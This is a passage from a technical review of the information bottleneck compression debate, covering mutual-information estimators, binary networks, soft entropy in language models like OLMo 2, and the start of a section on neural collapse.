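Kernel density estimators use this formula. They place a small Gaussian around each representation and estimate the entropy of the combined distribution. The width of the Gaussian plays the same role as bin width. If the researcher keeps it fixed, the estimated mutual information can change only if the activations spread out, shrink or cluster.

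The network itself contains no noise, so the amount the researcher adds has no natural value. If a linear unit has variance 1 and the researcher adds noise of variance 1, the estimate is $\tfrac12\log_2 2$, or half a bit. If we multiply the unit's output by 10 and have the next layer divide by 10, the network computes the same function, but with the same noise the estimate becomes $\tfrac12\log_2 101$, or about 3.3 bits. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that make identical predictions but have different estimates.

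### One neuron with a growing weight

Saxe and colleagues explain the tanh result with a single neuron. Its input $x$ is a standard normal variable, and its output is $\tanh(wx)$. The table gives the entropy of this output for 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, as in the 2017 experiment. The last column uses ReLU instead of tanh, with the same bin width and as many bins as the outputs need.

| Weight $w$ | tanh outputs in the two end bins | Estimate for tanh (bits) | Estimate for ReLU (bits) |
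|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 74% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, the outputs lie close to zero and occupy only a few bins. At a weight of 1, they cover all 30 bins almost evenly, and the estimate is near its maximum of $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. As the weight grows, the outputs concentrate in the first and last bins. Eventually the binned output contains little more than the sign of the input, and the estimate approaches one bit.

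A network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones will therefore appear to go through fitting and then compression. But $\tanh(wx)$ is invertible for every weight above zero, so the exact output always determines the input. The ReLU neuron does discard information, because it maps every negative input to zero, but its mutual information estimate keeps rising.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so extreme saturation can cause real compression. In the usual 64-bit format, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its argument exceeds about 19. At a weight of 100, this happens for every input above 0.19, so a program would lose information about most inputs. But the estimate has already dropped by more than two bits at a weight of 5, where rounding has almost no effect.

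If a network rounds its activations to a few values as part of its own computation, the bins are no longer arbitrary and the mutual information is finite. Binary networks therefore allow a fairer test of the 2017 claim.

### Noise, generalisation and irrelevant inputs

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether random batches cause compression. They trained tanh networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from the entire training set and so has no batch noise. The mutual information estimates fell about as much as they had with random batches. The change from consistent to noisy gradients also appeared in networks that did not compress, so the fact that it coincided with compression in the 2017 experiments is weak evidence that it causes compression.

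They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. A random walk makes the weights unpredictable from one training run to another, but compression concerns how uncertain the input remains when we know the activations of one particular network. The first kind of uncertainty can grow without the second changing.

They produced all four combinations of compressing or not and generalising or not. The original tanh networks compressed and generalised, while tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed and overfitted. Among deep linear networks, for which they could calculate the information exactly after adding noise to the measurement, one generalised well and another overfitted, and neither compressed. These are small networks trained on artificial tasks, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that compression, as measured here, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

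An experiment by Saxe and colleagues supports part of the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The network's information about the noise inputs rose and then fell, while its information about the useful inputs increased. Its total information showed no compression phase. A network may therefore discard irrelevant detail while it is still learning, even if a plot of its total information doesn't show this.

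### The reply and the adaptive estimators

Shwartz-Ziv replies in his thesis that the ReLU result came from a poor choice of bins. Saxe and colleagues used 100 bins to cover the full range of activations across all layers and epochs. ReLU has no upper limit, so a few large values late in training can greatly widen this range. If the largest activation in the run is 100, a layer that never exceeds 1 falls entirely into the lowest bin, and the estimate for that layer is zero. The estimate then rises as the activations grow, regardless of how else they change.

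This objection is fair, and Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) addressed it in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small networks on the 12-bit task and found that the largest activations in different layers and epochs could differ by a factor of 100. They therefore chose new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They also used a kernel estimator whose noise increased with the layer's largest activation.

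With these estimators, some ReLU networks compressed, some only gained information and some hardly changed, although the runs differed only in their random initialisation. In some runs, compression came before fitting, the reverse of the order reported in 2017. Averaged over 50 runs, the ReLU curves were almost flat. Networks with some other unbounded activation functions, such as ELU and Swish, did compress on average. The estimate can therefore fall without saturation, but the results don't support a universal compression phase.

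Adaptive bins measure a different aspect of the geometry, not the true mutual information. For the single tanh neuron above, 30 bins with equal counts give 4.9 bits at every weight, as long as rounding doesn't merge the outputs, so the compression in the table disappears. In a full layer, all the units share one set of bins, so the estimate can still change when units become more alike or when inputs cluster. The adaptive kernel estimate still depends somewhat on scale because, as Chelombiev and colleagues describe it, the noise variance grows in proportion to the largest activation, not its square.

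Weight decay made the ReLU networks compress strongly and also prevented overfitting. But when Chelombiev and colleagues compared individual networks, only compression in the last layer, which outputs the class probabilities, correlated with better generalisation. A classifier that becomes more confident produces fewer distinct patterns of probabilities, so the entropy of its binned output falls. The correlation may therefore reflect confidence more than the information the hidden layers discard.

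Shwartz-Ziv lists several other studies that found compression with ReLU, but the evidence is weaker than the list suggests. Elad and colleagues found it only with weight decay. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis also counts *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* as a positive result for ReLU, while Geiger reports that the ReLU networks in that paper did not compress. Shwartz-Ziv does not address the full-batch experiment in the reply, and still concludes in the chapter that noise in stochastic gradient descent causes compression.

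Some networks are invertible by design and still classify images very well, which is hard to reconcile with a need for compression. Shwartz-Ziv suggests that these networks gradually separate relevant from irrelevant information, and that the final classification step discards the irrelevant part. That may be true, but every classifier discards information when it outputs a single class, so this version of the claim no longer explains why some networks generalise better than others.

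### Networks that contain noise

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* instead made the noise part of the network, adding a little Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit during both training and measurement. The mutual information is then finite and describes the network that was actually trained.

On MNIST, convolutional networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1 made about 50 errors, as did an ordinary network. Errors rose to about 86 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5. At low noise, the internal representations also resembled those of the ordinary network, so low-noise networks are reasonable substitutes for it.

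The estimator requires a lot of computation. It passes each input through the network many times, treats the results as centres of Gaussian distributions and computes the entropy of the mixture. The researchers proved that the error shrinks as the number of samples grows, but the number needed increases exponentially with the width of the layer. For one small network, their guarantee required four billion samples. They used four million, after checking that more did not change the estimate.

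Their explanation of compression starts from a noisy neuron with four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. If the four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, the output identifies the input, and the mutual information is two bits. If training moves the first three outputs so close together that the noise makes them indistinguishable, only two groups remain, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. The mutual information then falls to 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the label, because the output still identifies the class but no longer distinguishes the three inputs that share one.

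In the larger noisy networks, mutual information fell in some cases and not in others, but it always tracked the degree of clustering. The researchers found similar clusters in ordinary networks without noise, where the binned estimate also tracked the clustering. Clustering by class therefore best explains the 2017 curves.

Clustering doesn't guarantee generalisation and isn't required for it. Geiger points to a noisy tanh network from the same study. A constraint on its weights prevented compression, and its representations did not cluster by class, but it was as accurate as any in the study.

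### Different estimators on similar networks

Another group of estimators replaces probabilities with a matrix of similarities. For $N$ inputs, the researcher builds an $N \times N$ matrix whose entries are close to one for nearby representations and close to zero for distant ones. Dividing the matrix by $N$ makes its eigenvalues sum to one, and their entropy serves as the entropy of the layer. This is the logarithm of the effective-rank formula, applied to similarities between inputs. If 10,000 representations all lie far apart, the entropy is $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.3 bits. If they form ten tight clusters of equal size, it is $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. What counts as far apart depends on the width of the similarity function, which the researcher chooses.

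Geiger's review makes it possible to compare four groups, led by Saxe, Elad, Noshad and Wickstrøm, that trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST.

| Group | Layer widths | Estimator | Compression with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | 1,024, 20, 20, 20 | Kernel density with fixed noise | No |
| Elad and colleagues | 784, 512, 512, 10 | A second neural network, with added noise | Only with weight decay |
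| Noshad and colleagues | 1,024, 20, 20 | Bins combined with random hashing | Yes |
| Wickstrøm and colleagues | 1,000, 20, 20, 20 | Similarity matrix | Yes |

The networks differ in some details, but the first, third and fourth are so similar that the estimator is the most likely reason for the disagreement. The similarity matrix does not always show compression either. Wickstrøm and colleagues saw compression in the deeper layers of VGG-16, but only in the output layer of a smaller convolutional network. Yu and colleagues used a similar method with a standard rule for the width and found no compression in a convolutional network with saturating units.

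Wide layers cause a further problem for binning. With just two bins per unit, 20 units have about a million possible combinations, and 1,000 units have more than $10^{300}$. Almost every input then gets its own combination, so the estimate stays at the logarithm of the number of inputs and cannot show any change. Geiger cites a convolutional network in which this happened in every layer, even with two bins per unit. The layers of a language model have thousands of units, far too many for this method.

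### Geiger's reading of the evidence

Geiger's table covers 20 studies. Five found no compression and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv himself co-wrote one of the five, a study of infinitely wide networks, with Alemi. Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it.

He also argues that many of the contradictions are only apparent. Curves computed with fixed bins and with adaptive bins have the same axis label but measure different things, so one can fall while the other rises and both can be correct. Most of the estimators respond to geometric compression, whether the cloud of activations shrinks or forms clusters.

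Shrinking activations can lower the estimate without clustering the inputs. If every activation in a 20-unit layer shrinks by a factor of ten, the arrangement of the inputs stays the same, but the estimate from fine, fixed bins can drop by as much as 66 bits, or 3.3 per unit, if there are enough inputs to show it. Weight decay tends to shrink activations, which may explain its effect in the fixed-noise study by Elad and colleagues. Shrinking can't fully explain the results for the networks with adaptive bins, because rescaling a layer doesn't change those estimates.

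Geiger still considers the information plane useful as a summary of geometry. It reduces a layer to two numbers per epoch, and overfitting often appears as a late fall in the estimated information about the label on held-out data. However, measuring the variance within and between classes is a more direct way to study clustering.

### The generalised bottleneck

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tried to preserve the idea of a compression phase by redefining it. Their theory is based on synergy, the information that several features provide only in combination. For example, if an output is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, neither bit alone provides any information about the output, but together they determine it.

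In place of the layer's information about the input, they measure

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(I(X^{-i};Q) + I(X^{i};Q)\Big),$$

where $X^i$ is one of the $N$ input features, $X^{-i}$ is all the others and $Q$ represents the network's predictions, weighted towards those that match the label. A fall means that single features, and sets with one feature missing, have become less informative about the predictions. No hidden layer appears in the formula. Even if this quantity always fell during training, it would not confirm that hidden layers discard information about the input.

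Westphal and colleagues tested five activation functions. With binned estimates, the new measure fell during training for all five, while the original measure fell only for tanh. The new measure also fell in ResNets with 20 to 110 layers, a common type of image classifier. It fell throughout training in the smallest of these, and separate phases began to appear only in the larger ones.

In an appendix, Westphal and colleagues repeat the experiments with two other estimators: a kernel density estimate and one based on a Gaussian copula, which first reshapes each variable into a normal distribution. Neither gave an interpretable pattern for the ResNets. They nevertheless conclude that the consistency across estimators strongly supports their theory. That is reasonable for some of the small networks, but not for the ResNets, where the compression phase appears with only one of the three methods.

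The binned ResNet result has another weakness. Westphal and colleagues reduced each image to 50 features and used 5,000 images with 30 bins. Binning 49 features jointly gives $30^{49}$ possible combinations, so almost every image has its own. Those features then appear to determine the prediction completely, and the first term in the formula equals the entropy of $Q$. A fall in that term could mean the predictions became less varied, with no change in how the network combines features.

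The appendix also shows that, seven years after the ReLU experiment, whether the original measure showed compression still depended on the estimator. In a comparison of five activation functions, binning showed compression only for tanh, kernel density estimates showed it for none, and the Gaussian copula often showed it for all five.

### Testing an estimate before interpreting it

The simplest test of whether a curve reflects mutual information is to double all the activations at one checkpoint and estimate again. True mutual information would not change. If the estimate changes by as much as it did during training, growth or shrinkage of the activations may explain the entire curve.

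Another way to test the estimates is to compare layers. By the data processing inequality, a later layer can't have more information about the input than an earlier one, so estimates that break this rule can't be close to the true mutual information. Geiger describes a network with a 2-unit layer followed by a 12-unit layer, in which the estimate was higher for the 12-unit layer throughout training because that layer had more bins available.

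Accuracy provides a check on the label axis, because Fano's inequality gives the minimum information about the label that a classifier needs to achieve a given error rate. For ten equally likely digits and 97% accuracy, the minimum is about 3 bits. Geiger cites a network with this accuracy whose last layer was estimated to carry only about 1 bit, so the estimator missed most of the information that the network evidently used.

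It may be better to ask how much of the input another model can recover. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) trained simple decoders to reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output, and reported the share of variance that the decoders recovered on new images. They compared trained layers with random layers of the same shape to separate the effects of training and architecture. Across nine image classifiers, recoverability generally fell with depth, but training raised it in some networks and lowered it in others.

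This score depends on the decoder and gives more weight to high-variance parts of the input, so it is not mutual information either. But it is finite without added noise, and with a linear decoder, rescaling the layer's output doesn't change it. Spiridonov and colleagues studied finished networks, but applying their method to a series of checkpoints, with the same inputs to the layer each time, could show whether training makes the details of those inputs harder to recover.

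## Testing for compression in binary networks and language models

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, revisited the dispute over the compression phase with networks that rounded every activation to one of a fixed number of levels during training and passed only the rounded values to the next layer. This removed the need to choose bins or add noise. On the 12-bit task from 2017, the last hidden layer lost information about the input when the units used tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU, so the activation function matters even when the information is calculated exactly.

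Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, reduced the number of activation levels to two. Each unit in their fully connected hidden layers outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, so a layer of ten units has 1,024 possible patterns. The weights are not restricted to two values. The step function has zero slope almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent, so the training algorithm computes gradients as if the function were a straight line for inputs between −1 and 1.

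As with binned activations, the layer's information about the input is the entropy of the patterns. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten doesn't change this entropy, because the sign of the unit's input stays the same. The changes of scale that distorted the earlier curves therefore don't affect this measure.

### How the sample size caps the estimate

Nothnagel and Geiger estimate the entropy with the plug-in estimator, which uses each pattern's observed frequency as its probability. With $N$ inputs, the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 N$ bits, which it reaches when every input has its own pattern. For 1,000 inputs, the maximum is 9.97 bits.

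The table shows the estimator's average output for 1,000 inputs if the units are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Units | True entropy (bits) | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.99 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.16 |
| 14 | 14 | 9.91 |
| 20 | 20 | 9.96 |

If training reduced a layer's entropy from 20 bits to 14, the estimate would fall by only about 0.06 bits. In Nothnagel and Geiger's simulations with 1,000 inputs, the estimates were too low once there were about seven or eight units. Using a theoretical result on the estimator's error, they conclude that 10,000 inputs are enough for about ten binary units and 800 inputs for about seven.

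They apply the same rule to earlier work. Raj and colleagues measured binary layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible patterns, using about 60,000 images. Lorenzen and colleagues used activations with 256 levels, and the rule would require around $10^{35}$ inputs for eight such units.

That criticism is fair for images, because a dataset contains only a sample of the possible images. It does not apply to the 12-bit task, because Lorenzen and colleagues used all 4,096 possible inputs and so had no sampling error. Nothnagel and Geiger measured their own networks for this task on only a fifth of the inputs, which they acknowledge is too few for the layers with eight and ten units. They could have avoided this problem by using all 4,096.

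### Compression in 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks by running 125 experiments three times each. They used the 12-bit task and the image datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of objects). The networks differed in their layers and weight decay strength, and each trained for 3,000 epochs.

To summarise each run, they compare the highest estimate at any epoch with the average over the last 50 epochs:

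$$\text{compression factor} = \frac{\hat I_{\max} - \bar I_{\text{last 50}}}{\hat I_{\max}}.$$

A layer that peaks at 8 bits and finishes at 6 has a compression factor of 25%. All the experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority the factor was at least 25%.

The clearest case was an MNIST network with ten units in its last hidden layer. The estimate dropped sharply within the first hundred epochs and finished just above $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, the entropy of ten equally common patterns. This suggests that nearly all images of the same digit came to produce the same pattern. The network classified 96.8% of the validation images correctly.

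This is good evidence that training can remove information from a hidden layer, since the fall here cannot come from a researcher's choice of bins. It is weaker evidence for the two phases reported in 2017. In the runs that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the information was highest at the first epoch, so no rise preceded the fall. They attribute this to random initial weights, which produce random, high-entropy binary patterns. In an ordinary network, small initial weights produce activations near zero, which occupy only a few bins. Much of the compression in binary networks may therefore be the loss of variety that the random weights created.

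The compression factor also does not show the order of events. In one FashionMNIST network, the information in the last hidden layer fell and then rose until it matched that of the layer before. Since the later layer is a function of the earlier one, equal entropies mean that their patterns correspond one to one, so by then the last layer was only relabelling the patterns it received. In a CIFAR-10 network that reached 53.3% accuracy, the information about the input fell early, faster than the information about the label rose. Both runs have a positive factor, although neither follows the 2017 description.

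Stronger weight decay clearly increased compression on the 12-bit task and CIFAR-10, but the effect was less clear on the other two datasets. Smaller activations cannot explain the increase, because a binary unit's output does not depend on the size of its input. In one MNIST design, stronger weight decay left more information in the layer. Nothnagel and Geiger describe this result as surprising and leave it for future study.

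### Compression and accuracy in the binary networks

If compression improved generalisation, networks with less information about the input at the end of training should be more accurate on validation data. Nothnagel and Geiger computed the rank correlation between the two for each group of networks. A negative correlation means that compressed networks did better, and a positive one that they did worse. These are some of the results for the last hidden layer:

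| Dataset | Network | What varied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Wide first layer, then 20, 20, 20 and 10 units | Weight decay | −0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, then 120, 84 and 10 units | Weight decay | −0.64 |
| 12-bit task | 10, 8, 6 and 4 units | Weight decay | 0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | 50, 10 and 10 units | Weight decay | 0.77 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck of 2 to 10 units | Bottleneck width | 0.86 |

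Of the 19 reported correlations, 12 are significantly positive, four are significantly negative and three are not significant. This count makes compression look more harmful than it probably is. In the bottleneck networks, the narrowest layer had two binary units, which allow only four possible patterns. Such a network can distinguish at most four of the ten classes, so its information and accuracy must both be low. The correlation of 0.86 may mostly show that a layer needs enough units.

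Even without the bottleneck networks, some correlations are positive and others negative. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a layer can compress by losing irrelevant detail or by losing information needed for the task, as happens when weight decay is too strong. The amount of information the layer keeps about the input doesn't distinguish these cases. The mixed correlations are strong evidence against a general rule that compressed representations generalise better in small binary networks.

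The method does not extend to large models. Nothnagel and Geiger measured only layers of up to ten units, and they expect that even a more sophisticated estimator would be unreliable for modern networks on common datasets.

### Soft entropy

Language models have thousands of units per layer, so measuring compression in them requires a different kind of estimate. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, ICLR 2026) argues that pretraining is a form of lossy compression, in which the model keeps only what helps it predict text. The evidence comes from soft entropy, an estimator from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). Soft entropy needs only one pass through the model and far less memory than binning every unit.

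The calculation for one layer has five steps:

1. Divide each token's representation by its length, which places it on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Choose 100 reference points at random on the same sphere.
3. Compute the cosine between each representation $z$ and each reference point $w_i$, and use softmax to turn the cosines into shares that add up to one:

$$q_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,w_i)/\varepsilon)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z,w_j)/\varepsilon)}.$$

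4. Average the shares over all tokens, compute the entropy of the 100 averages, and divide it by $\ln 100$, the largest possible value.
5. Repeat the last step for each group of tokens with the same label, average the results in proportion to the size of each group, and subtract this average from the overall entropy.

The number $\varepsilon$ is called the temperature. When it is low, almost all of a token's share goes to the nearest reference points, and raising it spreads the share more widely.

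Suppose there are four reference points and two equally common words. If the representations of "cat" divide evenly between the first two points and those of "dog" between the last two, the overall entropy is 1 and the entropy for each word is 0.5. The estimated information about the word is the difference, 0.5. If both words spread evenly over all four points, the estimate is zero.

Conklin and colleagues average this estimate over all layers and compute it for two kinds of label. They call the information about the input "complexity" and the information about the text that follows "expressivity". Ideally the input label would be the entire preceding context, but most long contexts occur only once, so they use the current token alone or with the one, two or three tokens before it. For the output label they use the same number of following tokens. They look beyond the next token because later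 predictions can also draw on the current token's representation, so errors in those predictions help to shape it during training.

### Expansion and compression in OLMo 2

Conklin and colleagues applied soft entropy to checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. In the 7B model, complexity and expressivity with single-token labels first rose together. In the second phase, which began at about the time the loss started to level off, complexity fell while expressivity stayed roughly constant. With complexity on the horizontal axis and expressivity on the vertical axis, the path looks like a "7". Bhatia (2026), in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, quotes Conklin making this comparison in a podcast interview. With labels of three or four tokens, both quantities fell in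 the second phase.

The 32B model also expanded and then compressed. The 1B model expanded but then oscillated, and its ratio of expressivity to complexity slowly worsened. Conklin and colleagues suggest that models below about seven billion parameters struggle to compress such complex data.

Their own appendix complicates this account. Pythia-1.4B did follow the two phases, while Pythia-6.9B was still expanding late in training. The amount of training data for each parameter fits the results better than size does:

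| Model | Training tokens per parameter (approximate) | Later part of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia-1.4B | 210 | Compression |
| OLMo 2 7B | 570 | Compression |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4,000 | Oscillation, with a slowly worsening ratio |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Some compression, but a poor ratio |

This pattern suggests that a model compresses only after training on enough data, and has trouble compressing if there is too much data for its size. Conklin and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the two Pythia models. They consider the 6.9B model undertrained, and suggest that the 1.4B model may compress better than OLMo 2 1B because it had far less data to compress. Five training runs from three families are too few to establish the pattern, particularly as the families also differ in their data and training recipes. Training one model size on several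 amounts of data would test it directly.

The thesis also reports five runs of Pythia-410M, trained on about 730 tokens per parameter, in which the overall soft entropy dropped early, recovered and then fell again late in training. This sequence resembles the spectral phases described earlier. Five runs of BERT, an older model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides, showed no overall compression, so not all language models compress by this measure.

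### What soft entropy responds to

Soft entropy ignores the length of a representation, so doubling every activation does not change the estimate. This removes one of the main faults of fixed bins. Conklin and colleagues also discard length because ordinary distances would require another pass through the data to find how far the representations extend. They add that cosines are standard in language research and cite evidence that vector length mostly encodes word frequency.

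The drawback is that the estimate omits any information carried by vector length. If a model stopped encoding word frequency in length and began encoding it in direction, soft entropy would show a gain in information, even though the model had encoded nothing new.

The temperature raises a larger problem. In a layer with 4,096 features, a random reference point is nearly perpendicular to almost everything, and most cosines lie within about 0.03 of zero. The temperature decides how much these small differences count. Suppose that there are only two reference points, and a token's cosines with them are 0.03 and 0.01:

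| Temperature | Share of the nearer point | Share of the farther point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.0051 | 98% | 2% |

Conklin's thesis used a temperature of 0.01 for every model. Conklin and colleagues instead set it from the number of features $d$ and the number of reference points $m$:

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d\ln m}}.$$

With 100 reference points, this gives a temperature of about 0.0103 for 1,024 features and 0.0051 for 4,096. Without the adjustment, wider layers would look more uniform just because their cosines are smaller. The adjustment is a sensible way to compare models of different widths, but the temperature, like bin width in the earlier experiments, is still the experimenter's choice rather than a property of the network.

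Conklin and colleagues found that the two phases in OLMo 2 7B remain when they use 50 reference points instead of 100, and when they use texts from two other datasets. For all three OLMo 2 sizes, weighting labels equally instead of by frequency made little difference to the pattern. None of these checks varies the temperature on its own, and halving the number of reference points raises the temperature in the formula by only about 8%.

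Soft entropy also depends on where the representations lie relative to the origin, because the method doesn't centre them. Suppose each token's representation is a vector of length 1, and training adds the same perpendicular vector of length 2 to every token. After normalisation, the part that distinguishes the tokens has length $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45. This shrinks the differences between tokens, as if the temperature had more than doubled. The entropy estimate should fall, even though subtracting the shared vector would recover the old representations exactly. Repeating the OLMo 2 measurements on centred representations would show whether such a shift contributes to the result.

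Soft entropy therefore measures geometric compression, as Geiger used the term in his earlier review. The fall in complexity in OLMo 2 7B means that a token's identity explains less of the variation in direction, but not necessarily that the identity is harder to recover from the representation.

The published tests of the estimator are also limited. In the thesis, Conklin tested it on single Gaussian clouds with 16 to 256 dimensions, for which the exact entropy is known. It was more accurate than binning each dimension and slightly less accurate than a slower method based on clustering. Conklin acknowledges that mixtures of Gaussians would be closer to real representations, but there is no formula for their exact entropy. *Learning is Forgetting* overstates the evidence when it says the estimator has been shown to converge to a distribution's true entropy. Elsewhere, the paper makes the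 weaker claim that its estimates can be used to compare models on the same data.

### The ratio and the missing bound

The information bottleneck bound is a curve showing the most information a representation can carry about the output for each amount it carries about the input. A representation on this curve is optimally compressed. Conklin and colleagues replace the curve with the straight line on which expressivity equals complexity. They call the ratio of expressivity to complexity "optimality", so a model on the line has an optimality of 1.

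They do this because the true curve is too hard to compute. The standard algorithm stopped converging for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens. For the largest vocabulary they could handle, the curve levelled off at 0.7 on their scale. No model exceeded a complexity of 0.15 with single-token labels, so they assume every model is on the straight part of the curve. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the line is generally looser than the true bound.

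The difference can be large. Suppose the input is a fair coin toss and the output copies it with a 10% chance of error. A representation that keeps the whole bit about the input has 0.53 bits about the output, so its ratio of output information to input information is 0.53. The best representation with half a bit about the input has 0.30 bits about the output, a ratio of 0.61. As the information about the input approaches zero, the best possible ratio rises only to 0.64. Every optimally compressed representation in this example has a ratio between 0.53 and 0.64, so a model with a ratio of 0.6 could be optimally compressed. The highest possible ratio depends on how predictable the output is, and the next token of a text is often hard to predict.

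With short contexts, a language model can lie above the line. The data processing inequality guarantees that expressivity cannot exceed complexity only if the input label contains everything the representation can draw on, and a language model's representation also draws on earlier tokens. For example, suppose a dataset contains two equally common texts, "red then red" and "blue then blue". At the word "then", a good model's representation encodes the colour, so it has one bit of information about the next token. The current token is always "then", so the representation has zero bits of information about it, which puts the model above the line.

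Longer labels reduce this problem but introduce another. If a four-token sequence occurs only once, its group contains a single representation, and the estimator counts nearly all of that representation's distinctiveness as information about the sequence. The same applies to the tokens that follow. If every sequence were unique, complexity and expressivity would be equal and the ratio would be exactly 1, even in an untrained network. Conklin and colleagues warn that the four-token estimates are noisy, and some finished models appear above the line. They consider the estimates for up to three tokens reliable because they settle after about 5,000 texts. Since the ratio changes during training, rare sequences can't explain the whole result, but they may be part of why models look closer to optimal with longer labels.

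A rising ratio still shows that directions in a large language model's representation have become more closely related to the following text, relative to the current input. Showing that the model is approaching optimal compression would require a bound that nobody has computed for these models.

### Soft entropy and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 finished models from six families by their average score on six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science questions and instruction following. The estimates for the first three rows use single-token labels.

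| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Ratio of expressivity to complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is how much the representations reveal about whether a text contains an answer that raters preferred or one they rejected. The correlation of 0.76 is high, but Conklin and colleagues note that preferred answers are often more relevant or more correct. A better model may separate preferred from rejected answers simply because it can recognise a correct answer. The ratio had almost no correlation with the instruction-following benchmark (0.07), while preference information had a moderate one (0.39).

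In the companion essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin explains that compression might improve performance because discarding irrelevant detail should bring together inputs that call for similar responses, so that what a model learns about one carries over to the others. The correlation of 0.52 is weak evidence for this idea. The 47 models are not independent, because models from one family share data and training methods. The models also split text into tokens differently, which changes the labels behind the estimates. Conklin and colleagues adjust for parameter count, but that does not remove differences between families.

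They suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop pretraining or which checkpoint to keep, and plan to test this in future work. To be useful for these decisions, the ratio would have to predict performance among checkpoints or repeated runs of one model.

Conklin's thesis includes a similar comparison, but for overall soft entropy instead of the ratio. Across 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, overall entropy at the end of pretraining had no significant correlation with later accuracy on either of two language tasks (0.04 and −0.15). Accuracy correlated more strongly with the type of information the entropy reflected. Models did better on a task that requires relating two pieces of text if more of their entropy reflected neighbouring tokens (0.41), and better at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative if more of it reflected individual tokens (0.25).

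## Measuring how tightly classes cluster late in training

Clustering by class explains many of the information-plane curves, and anyone with labelled inputs can measure it without estimating information. The measurement compares two kinds of variance. Within-class variance is the average squared distance between a representation and the mean of its class. Between-class variance is the average squared distance between a class mean and the global mean. For a representation $h$ of class $c$, with class mean $\mu_c$ and global mean $\mu_G$, the covariance matrices are

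$$\Sigma_W = \text{average of } (h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^{\top} \text{ over inputs}, \qquad \Sigma_B = \text{average of } (\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^{\top} \text{ over classes}.$$

When the classes are equally common, these two matrices add up to the full covariance matrix. The trace of each matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the corresponding variance.

### Neural collapse in image classifiers

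Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they stopped making errors on the training images. They used three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. The cross-entropy loss can keep falling after the last error disappears, because it decreases as the network assigns higher probability to the correct class.

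In this final stretch, four changes progressed together in the last layer before the classifier. Papyan and colleagues named them neural collapse:

1. The representations of each class gather at their class mean.
2. The class means become equally distant from the global mean and spread as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two of them, measured from the global mean, approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Two means end up opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle, and ten are about 96 degrees apart.
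3. The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues prove for two standard kinds of optimal classifier that the last two properties follow from the first two.

The collapse was far from complete on hard datasets. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in the 2020 results was about $10^{-4}$ on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet.

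Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse improves generalisation. Test accuracy was higher at the last epoch than at the first epoch without training errors in 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and network, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. The exceptions include DenseNet on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. This is weak evidence that collapse helps, because the learning rate dropped tenfold twice in each run, which can also raise accuracy, and Papyan and colleagues had picked the starting learning rate that gave the best test result at the last epoch.

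### A two-class example

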